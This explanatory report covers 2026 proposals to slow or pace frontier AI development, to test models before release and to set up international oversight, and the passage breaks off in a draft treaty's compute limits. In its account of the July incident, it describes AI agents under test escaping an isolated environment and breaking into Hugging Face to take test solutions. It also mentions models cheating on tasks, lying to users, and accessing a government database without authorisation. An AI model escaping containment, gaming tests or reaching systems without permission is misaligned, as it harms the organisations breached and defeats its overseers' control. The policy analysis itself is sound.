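# Slowing the Release of Frontier AI Models and Creating an International Oversight Body: The Proposals and the Arguments

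## What is being proposed, and the events behind it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in the United States. For about a decade, academics and campaigners have warned that this work is dangerous, and some have called for it to slow down or stop. In 2026, company founders, chief scientists and more than a thousand employees made a similar argument, and governments began to discuss who should test frontier models and whether an international body should supervise them.

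The proposals apply at different stages of a model's development, so following one model from its first training run to its public release makes them easier to understand.

### The life of a model

Developers first train a model by running a very large computation that adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In a later phase, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Proposals for a pause would mostly suspend training runs above some level of capability or of compute (the computing power a run uses).

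The companies already have their own rules for this stage. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found commitments to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the protections against it are ready. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches "High" before deploying it, and a model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy it. In September 2026, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but conceded that documentation as rigorous as aviation's or nuclear power's is still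 an aspiration.

Next the company uses the model internally, often for AI research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats this internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external deployment. Outsiders easily overlook it, and a rule that applies only at release does not cover it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on April 7, 2026, but its research staff were using a preview version in March, when the company polled 130 of them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model as without any AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

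An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves in a risky domain. Evaluations can happen at any stage, but the testing proposals concentrate on the weeks before release. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed that companies give a new standards body their models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them to enter the US market. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants a federal agency that from its first day could block releases, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI's June proposal is weaker than both. According to an account on longform.social, it would make government evaluation compulsory but give the government no power to approve or block a release.

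A developer can release a model all at once or in stages. A staged release, like Anthropic's release of Mythos, might begin with government testers, then extend to selected users and finally to the public. Even after general release, the developer usually runs the model on servers it controls, so it can add filters or withdraw access. It loses that control if it releases the model's weights openly, because anyone can download the parameters and run them anywhere, and nobody can recall the copies. Every check therefore has to happen before the weights are released.

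### Four requests under one name

Press reports use "pause" and "slowdown" for four requests that have quite different consequences:

- Pause training. Developers temporarily stop building models above some level. Models already in use stay in use.
- Delay release. A developer holds back a finished model while testers examine it or defenders prepare. Training and internal deployment carry on.
- Pace the whole frontier. Governments or companies deliberately set the speed of progress for all frontier developers, which may mean slower without meaning zero.
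- Build the ability to do any of these later. Engineers and diplomats work out the monitoring, the agreements and the triggers. Nothing slows down in the meantime.

Anthropic's June statement belongs to the last group. The company wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause", and that it expected to use the option only if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was "urging an industrywide pause in AI development". Headlines also presented *Pacing the Frontier*, a July letter, as a call for a slowdown, although the AI company employees who signed it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. Examples are CNN's report, which ABC7 ran as *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), and Euronews' *The people building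 AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported more accurately that the signatories want the tools to slow down "if it ever becomes necessary".

Supporting one of these proposals does not mean supporting the others. A person can sign the July letter and think a pause today would be a mistake. Delayed release may satisfy someone worried mainly about criminals misusing a model, but it does little for someone worried about what the model does inside the laboratory, where it keeps running. The proposals also need different numbers of participants. Pacing, by definition, requires everyone at the frontier to take part, while a single company can pause its own training immediately, as OpenAI has done. Anthropic thinks a pause by one company would change who the front-runner is and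 accomplish much less than a joint pause.

### Recursive self-improvement

Much of the urgency in these documents comes from the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train better AI systems with little human involvement. Progress would then depend mainly on compute, and much less on how many good researchers a company employs. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) notes that OpenAI had written about the danger in December 2025. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a chance of over 60% that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

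Anthropic says that this has not happened and is not inevitable. Its June statement relies on internal measurements. By May 2026, its AI model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Anthropic also regularly tests how much Claude can speed up the training code for a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

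The models' weak spot is choosing what to work on. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a detour, showed its models the work up to that point, and had another copy of Claude judge the next step they proposed. The judge preferred Mythos Preview's step to the human's in 64% of cases. In a second set of 127 moments, where the human's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. Improving mainly on poor decisions is some way short of directing a research programme.

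Still, even partial automation of AI research changes the policy problem, because more of the risky activity then takes place inside the company, before any sale. Inspection before sale was the natural remedy when the debate was about whether a given model was safe to sell. Flaws may also accumulate as models build their successors. Anthropic worries that the rare misalignment in today's models (behaviour at odds with what their developers intended) could become more frequent and harder to understand.

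Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks AI models can reliably complete on their own has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months previously. At the faster rate, task length grows eightfold in a year, rather than a little over threefold. It would grow by about 19% during a 30-day review, and 64-fold during the two years a legislature might need to pass a statute. On these figures, a month of testing seems a small delay, and ordinary lawmaking seems very slow. The trend may not hold. Anthropic considers a stall possible but unlikely, and it has already found that human review of code has become a bottleneck as the writing of code speeds up.

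### How the matter reached governments in 2026

The Trump administration had taken a hands-off approach to AI regulation until April 7, when Anthropic revealed that Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. The disclosure pushed Washington into acting as a gatekeeper, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. By mid-July, officials had intervened twice to restrict or delay access to frontier models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The company proposals came in the same weeks, with OpenAI's and Anthropic's in June and Hassabis's on July 14. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similarly designed plan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

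By then the July incident was becoming public. On July 16 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself) had broken into part of its systems. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and the company had found no tampering with its public models. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible.

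Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could attack computer systems and had relaxed some of their usual restraints for the test. OpenAI (2026) identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. They got out of the isolated test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face to take the solutions to the test. They also entered a few accounts at other services, and Axios names Modal Labs as a second affected company. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

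OpenAI deactivated the prototype, tightened its infrastructure controls, which slowed research somewhat, and asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to assess how the models had behaved. It paused frontier training in August (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*) and again in September, after its agents had probed government websites (KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). By November it was monitoring every internal use of models with access to tools, and had concluded that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that models under test reached real organisations (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*).

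OpenAI never intended to release the prototype, so a requirement to test models before release would not have applied to it. The prototype caused the damage during an evaluation, the activity that the testing proposals rely on.

The staff letter appeared on July 28, a week after OpenAI's admission, and Willison (2026) quotes a count of 1,324 signatures by August 2. In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents and on a dialogue about AI in November, according to the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

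### Five positions and four disputed questions

By the end of the year most participants held one or more of these positions:

- Prepare the means to slow down, and decide later whether to use them. The signatories of the staff letter and Anthropic hold this view.
- Stop now. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published a statement whose signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would stay until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support.
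- Test every frontier model before release. Hassabis and Amodei both argue for this, and differ on whether an industry-funded body or a federal agency should do it.
- Build an international body. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants a US-led forum on the pattern of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets as leverage.
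- Do not delay. Opponents of a slowdown point to the lead that China might gain and to the enormous investment at stake, and some critics of the testing schemes expect the largest companies to end up writing rules that keep out smaller ones.

The positions overlap. Hassabis would let the testing body coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary, and hopes it would lead to international standards. Altman has also spoken publicly of a need to pace development.

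Much of the remaining disagreement is about four questions. One is whether a slowdown in the United States would let China or another state take the lead, which matters for every proposal that would delay American companies. Another is whether the parties to an agreement could verify that the others were keeping it. Anthropic, which wants the option of a pause, concedes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Some proposals need more verification than others. A government can keep an untested model off its own market without inspecting any foreign data centres, whereas a worldwide halt depends almost entirely on inspection.

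The case for testing depends heavily on whether tests before release find the dangers that matter, including those that arise before anyone plans a release. Every form of delay also raises the question of whether the extra time makes AI safer. Researchers and governments might use the time to fix problems, but a stock of unused computing power (a "compute overhang") might also build up during a pause and allow a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends.

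## The case for preparing the means to slow down before they are needed

Preparing to slow down is the least demanding of the five positions and the one endorsed by more than a thousand employees of AI companies. Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on July 28, asks only that the US government support international work on technical and political tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

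### The letter and its signatories

The request is specifically about "automated AI development." The signatories worry mainly about AI systems that do AI research, and they want a way to control the speed of that work.

Supporters of preparing early point out that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. They argue that nobody can predict well how much this would speed up progress, but that there is a real risk of capabilities growing faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Society may then want more time to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not yet exist.

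This case does not ask anyone to slow down now, though some headlines suggested otherwise. Stan (2026) correctly wrote on the first evening, in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, "It is not a call to stop."

Stan counted 1,134 signatures that day, 1,224 by the next day and 1,324 by August 2. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was the only chief executive among the twenty names at the top of the list. The others included four more Anthropic co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki), Meta AI (Shengjia Zhao) and Thinking Machines (John Schulman), and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter.

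Support for the letter varied by company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces Andrew Trask's tally from the first evening, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn. Trask found 546 signatories at Anthropic (9.8% of staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google and Google DeepMind (1.9%). Meta's staff also signed in substantial numbers, but Elon Musk's SpaceXAI was conspicuously absent. The LinkedIn figures include everyone who lists the company as an employer, whatever their job, and Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people. The letter is therefore decent evidence of what leading researchers think, but much weaker evidence of what company staff think in general.

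In their personal comments, the signatories differed on whether AI development should slow down or stop. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wants companies and countries to coordinate a slowdown. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thinks the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A colleague who posts as viemccoy is against stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, does not know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, but thinks it would be "negligent" to have no plan for one. Schulman would like the companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves, before the government gets involved. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause".

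Mowshowitz thinks the drafters got this breadth on purpose. They separated preparing from acting, chose "pace" over "pause", and avoided spelling out how bad the risks might be. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, calls the result "softpedaling". He thinks security measures and oversight will be useless once AI systems are rapidly improving themselves, and that the signatories should have asked for the option to stop before that point. Mowshowitz agrees on the substance but expects that many people wouldn't have signed if the statement had used the word "stop". That seems right given the reasons viemccoy and Ball gave for signing. It also means that the number of signatures is weak evidence of support for any actual slowdown.

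### What the companies had already written

Anthropic and OpenAI had both published similar ideas in June. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, appeared on June 4. Besides the figures on AI-written code, it describes an April experiment that is more relevant to the letter because it was research from start to finish.

Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. But humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did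 not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

Favaro and Clark argue that AI rarely advances through brilliant ideas, in answer to the objection that choosing the problem is the hard part. They say that researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and that Claude is now good at this. Even if Claude never acquires good judgement about what to study, each researcher could direct far more work than before. They also acknowledge that when one part of a process speeds up, the parts that have not sped up set the overall pace, a limit known in computing as Amdahl's law.

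Anthropic set demanding conditions for a pause. Several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. The parties would also have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. None of these arrangements exists yet. Anthropic promised to research them and to bring together policymakers, other companies and outside researchers to discuss them.

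OpenAI's version came four days later, in *Built for broad benefit* by Sam Altman and Pachocki (2026), which some press reports called "Built to benefit everyone". It called for an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts. One of the organisation's goals would be to let the world slow frontier development when necessary, so that safety work and society's defences can keep up.

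The same plan lists building an automated AI researcher as the first of OpenAI's three main goals. Altman and Pachocki expect that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. OpenAI is therefore trying to build the same technology whose pace of development these tools are meant to control. They argue that alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) is a hard research problem, and that researchers will need AI help to solve it in time.

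This position is coherent, but it leaves little room for error. If Altman and Pachocki are right, slowing down too early means losing the help, while waiting too long means losing control. The period in which slowing down would be useful might last only a few months, so anyone who holds this position has more reason than most to want the tools ready beforehand.

### The argument and its weak points

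Put together, the letter and the June statements amount to this argument:

1. AI systems may soon automate enough AI research that capabilities grow faster than people can understand or control them.
2. No company or country can slow the frontier by slowing down alone.
3. The tools for slowing down together would take years to build.
4. Building them commits nobody to using them, and costs little compared with needing them and not having them.

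Therefore governments and companies should start building them now.

The signatories' conclusion depends on the point about cost, though they never state it. Economists call this reasoning an argument from option value, meaning that it can be worth spending money now to keep a choice open, even if you may never make that choice. Let p be the probability that the world will need to slow down, q the probability that the tools work, L the harm that a working slowdown would prevent, and C the cost of building the tools plus any harm from their misuse. Building them is worthwhile if p × q × L is greater than C. If, for illustration, p is 10% and q is 20%, L only has to be more than fifty times C. Anyone who thinks loss of control could kill millions of people can easily conclude that L is that large.

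If the tools for slowing down take five years to build and the need for them becomes obvious only one year ahead, waiting for clear evidence means not having them in time. Clark forecast, according to Axios, that a model will probably train its own successor within about two years.

Many critics dispute the claim about acceleration. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus called Anthropic's June statement a "bait and switch" because the evidence concerned faster programming tools under human supervision. OpenAI had written two days earlier that there were only preliminary signs of recursive self-improvement. These are fair points against predictions of imminent takeoff, but they weaken the case for preparation less, because it only requires acceleration to be a serious possibility, even if an unlikely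 one. Rejecting that case on this ground would mean putting the probability of acceleration close to zero.

A company can slow itself down without its rivals. OpenAI has done so twice this year, and Altman said in September that his company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026). A company ahead of its rivals can also give up some of its lead without falling behind. The common claim that nobody can slow down alone is therefore too strong. Anthropic made the narrower claim that a company cannot slow the others.

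Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and educator whom Willison (2026) quotes, suggested a way round this. The company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. The frontier would then stop advancing, because the others would only be catching up. Howard does not himself want to slow self-improvement, but he argued that a company which does should act this way. The scheme works only until a rival overtakes the leader. The new leader would then have to stop too, so every company would need to accept the rule and someone would need to decide which model was best. Howard's proposal is therefore another coordination tool, though perhaps one that is easy to adopt.

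Anthropic compares the time needed to build these tools with the history of arms control, particularly the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. Developing the equipment and trust for such regimes took decades. Some domestic tools can come much faster. In September Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and by November they had started. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the letter, also wants to start domestically, with more openness about frontier training and internal deployment. The claim that the tools would take years therefore holds best for international ones, which are the ones the signatories requested.

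Researchers at Fudan University argue that treaties are so slow to negotiate that models would go through several generations in the meantime, and the parties might end up regulating capabilities that no longer mattered. This is a good reason not to write particular models or test scores into an agreement, but it is hardly a reason to start later.

The remaining term is the cost, C. Pacing tools would be powerful, and whoever controlled them could use them for other ends. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected in September to the idea that a few powerful companies in one country should agree on limits for everybody under an antitrust waiver. Viemccoy, who signed the letter, fears a bureaucracy that keeps adding conditions nobody can meet. Neither worry shows that the tools are a bad idea, but C includes these risks as well as engineers' salaries, and its size depends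 on who runs the system.

Another drawback is that preparation can take the place of action. Anthropic wrote that a credible pause must specify its trigger, yet neither its own June statement nor the letter proposes one. Without a trigger, people can always find a reason to wait for more evidence. Reactions to the Hugging Face break-in illustrate the problem. Before it, Mowshowitz would have called a forced slowdown premature. Afterwards, he thought OpenAI in particular might need to halt and fix severe misalignment. The letter's signatories had seen the same incident and still asked only for the option to slow down. The case for building the tools still holds, but accepting it doesn't settle when to use them, and nobody has yet specified that.

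### Do the companies mean it?

The suspicion that Anthropic was acting in bad faith began with the timing of *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic raised $65 billion in late May at a valuation of $965 billion, filed confidential papers for a public share offering on June 1, and published the piece three days later. On June 9 it released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Fudan University point out that the figures Anthropic offered as a warning would also interest investors, since they show how far ahead its technology is. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, was blunter in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, saying, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down."

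Anthropic's record gives the sceptics another reason for doubt. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, recalls that in February the company dropped its promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, explained that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone". He was applying the same reasoning as the letter to a promise that had become burdensome.

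Some critics also say the companies want rules that suit them. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, has long accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning the use of regulation to hold back competitors. He thinks the real targets are cheaper open-source models. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research wondered whether Anthropic wanted to preserve the current competitive order or gain time for its own development.

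One reply is that the companies have backed some of their statements with actions that could hurt them financially. Altman announced in September that OpenAI would not go public this year because it had too much safety work to do (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Anthropic had earlier refused to drop its limits on military use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by naming it a supply-chain risk, which the company said could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. That dispute was not about slowing down, and Fudan University's researchers read it as brand-building, but risking that much revenue is an unlikely way to please investors.

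Amodei did not support a pause in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that a pause made little sense then because models were too weak to show the behaviour that safety researchers needed to study. Today's models do show it. This explanation is plausible, but someone who had changed his mind for commercial reasons would also give it.

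Dave Karpf's criticism in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) is better because it accepts that Amodei means what he writes. Karpf observes that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public", and that each of his proposals benefits Anthropic. Karpf's example is the outside evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Banks admit supervisors because the government makes them. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill, and who could earn several times as much by joining it, will find it hard to stay independent.

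Karpf's objection applies much more to the detailed plans than to the July letter. The letter asks the government to develop tools, which gives Anthropic no particular advantage, and hundreds of its competitors' employees signed it. The advantage comes from deciding what the tools measure, who operates them and which companies must obey. A self-interested company can be the wrong one to design the means of slowing down, even if it is right that the world needs them.

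### What has happened since

The first government response was mostly confidential. Tucker (2026) reported on August 7, in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, that the White House and the companies had a new process for advanced models.

The company heads then went further than their staff had. On September 12, a few days after the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", Amodei wrote that companies must actually slow how fast they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. His plan starts with evaluators inside every frontier company. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and speed limits, with help from their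 governments. The last step is to try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He thinks a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses would be the easiest thing to agree on with them, and a limit on the speed of self-improvement much harder.

Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, all backed him within nine hours. Altman added that pacing would have significant costs but would be "well worth" them. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to go ahead without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". By that test, the results so far are mixed. OpenAI paused its frontier training again later that month, and both companies agreed to admit evaluators, but neither has announced a lasting limit on how fast it improves its models.

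Donald Trump was unsympathetic and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On September 29 he and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised internal controls, independent audits and oversight by their boards. Kanchwala (2026) noted in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord is voluntary and creates no binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also backed building more data centres that day.

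Audits could become part of a pacing system, because a company can show that it has slowed down only if outsiders can see what it is training. The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on in September might also help. But neither is itself a tool for pacing, and the US government has not publicly taken up the international effort that the signatories requested.

Amodei later turned to legislation, and on November 30 his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five elements. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit outside evaluators. Speed limits would keep companies short of full recursive self-improvement, and the law would also pace the frontier as a whole. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. In June Anthropic wanted the world to have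 the option of a temporary pause, but Amodei now calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

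## The case for stopping frontier development now

People who want to stop now think Amodei has his condition for stopping backwards. They argue that nobody yet knows how to control a system much more capable than people, so developers should stop until somebody does. In their view, preparing to slow down later is risky because it depends on someone recognising the last safe moment when it arrives.

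### Why not wait?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes the most detailed version of the argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It starts from how developers make models. An automated process adjusts hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and nobody can read a model's goals from the result or write goals into it. Companies still can't reliably stop users from talking models into forbidden answers, or stop models from cheating on tasks and lying to users. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only at levels of capability where people could no longer recover from a mistake.

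Supporters of a halt also point out that nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop a dangerous capability. If a developer discovers one only after training, governments have to control every computer that could run the model, as well as those that could train its successor. While governments wait, AI chips spread to more owners, and some governments may start building secret data centres. Supporters therefore argue that waiting increases the risk and makes a halt harder to enforce.

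A made-up example shows how much advance warning matters. Suppose each new generation of models has a 3% chance of being the first that nobody can control. If nobody can identify that generation beforehand, five more generations carry a risk of 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. If tests would identify it in time in four cases out of five, the risk falls to 0.6% per generation and about 3% in total. People who don't trust the tests will therefore want to stop, though those who do can reasonably prefer to carry on and prepare.

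Both sides can cite the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against OpenAI, the company did not discover what its agents had done until days afterwards, which suggests that developers notice dangerous behaviour late. But the incident was a warning that did no irreversible damage, and OpenAI paused training the following month. People who would rather wait before stopping development expect more warnings like it. That expectation is reasonable if progress stays gradual, but much less so if AI systems start to automate AI research and capabilities jump within months, as the signatories of the July staff letter fear.

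Altman and Pachocki give a different reason for continuing development, which is that researchers need AI's help to solve alignment. Scher and colleagues grant that this might work if the companies were far more cautious than they are. But they worry that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and that stronger ones are dangerous to build before it is solved. The early systems would also have to be either already aligned or useful under tight control, and they doubt that anyone could be confident of either.

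Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of human extinction is far more than enough to justify stopping frontier development, since regulators of nuclear power and other industries act on risks hundreds of times less likely. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task. That share is alarming, though most of the respondents gave a lower figure.

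### From an open letter to a lawsuit

The first petition to get wide attention was much more modest. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories in an open letter to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No pause followed, and Musk announced his own AI company that July.

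Developers have since trained many models beyond GPT-4 without a catastrophe, so the letter's critics can fairly say that its threshold was far too low. Its defenders can answer that the lack of a catastrophe doesn't show that the risk was low. The letter's six-month limit was another weakness, because the pause would have ended whether or not anyone had learned to control the models.

PauseAI, a protest group that Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a pause with no fixed end. It proposes a treaty and an international AI safety agency, and large training runs would need the agency's approval. Work on the most powerful general systems could resume once developers knew how to make them safe and the public had democratic control over them. PauseAI would not restrict most narrow AI.

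In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute also dropped the time limit. Its new petition, quoted in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed it, according to the petition's page, *Statement on Superintelligence*.

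The signatories have little else in common. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the Duke and Duchess of Sussex alongside Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time among the signatories, and calls them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

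That breadth is partly due to how much the petition leaves open. According to an early commentary, *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, the petition rules out only actions with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence, and does not necessarily call for any particular policy in the short term. Someone who thinks superintelligence is thirty years away could sign it and still be happy for OpenAI to train its next model. The signatures therefore show wide opposition to building superintelligence under present conditions, but are weaker evidence of support for stopping frontier development today.

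On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The plaintiffs, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

The nonprofits' case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a judge order a company to end an unlawful or unfair business practice. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they also accuse the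 companies of creating a public nuisance, meaning harm to the public's health or enjoyment of property, and cite both past incidents and possible future ones.

The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) takes much of its evidence from the defendants. It quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's share offering documents, which warn that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The past harms it lists include an AI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

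These admissions make it awkward for the companies to call the fears absurd. The plaintiffs still have to persuade a judge that the risk of a future catastrophe, together with incidents that were mostly small, justifies shutting down a whole line of research. They also need to have lost money or property themselves, and Swenson reports that they claim to have diverted resources from other work to deal with the dangers. California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss in 2023, in a doctors' association's case against the insurer Aetna, so this requirement may be easier to meet than it looks.

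As of November 13, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny. Lawyers were sceptical in September that anyone could sue to stop AI before a disaster, according to Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*. State governments have made narrower requests. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight other states want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values. ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a September lawsuit with the opposite complaint, that four of the companies illegally agreed to slow down.

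Even a complete victory in the San Francisco case would bind only the companies involved. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they think the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They therefore want a treaty that covers everyone.

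### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues drafted fifteen articles, with commentary, for an international agreement modelled on those for arms control. The draft addresses the ambiguity in the Statement on Superintelligence by having each country give up all work that materially advances towards superintelligence, since nobody knows which step would produce it. The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A technical body would set the details, but either country could veto its decisions.

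The main limits apply to training compute, which the draft counts in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation:

- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without permission.
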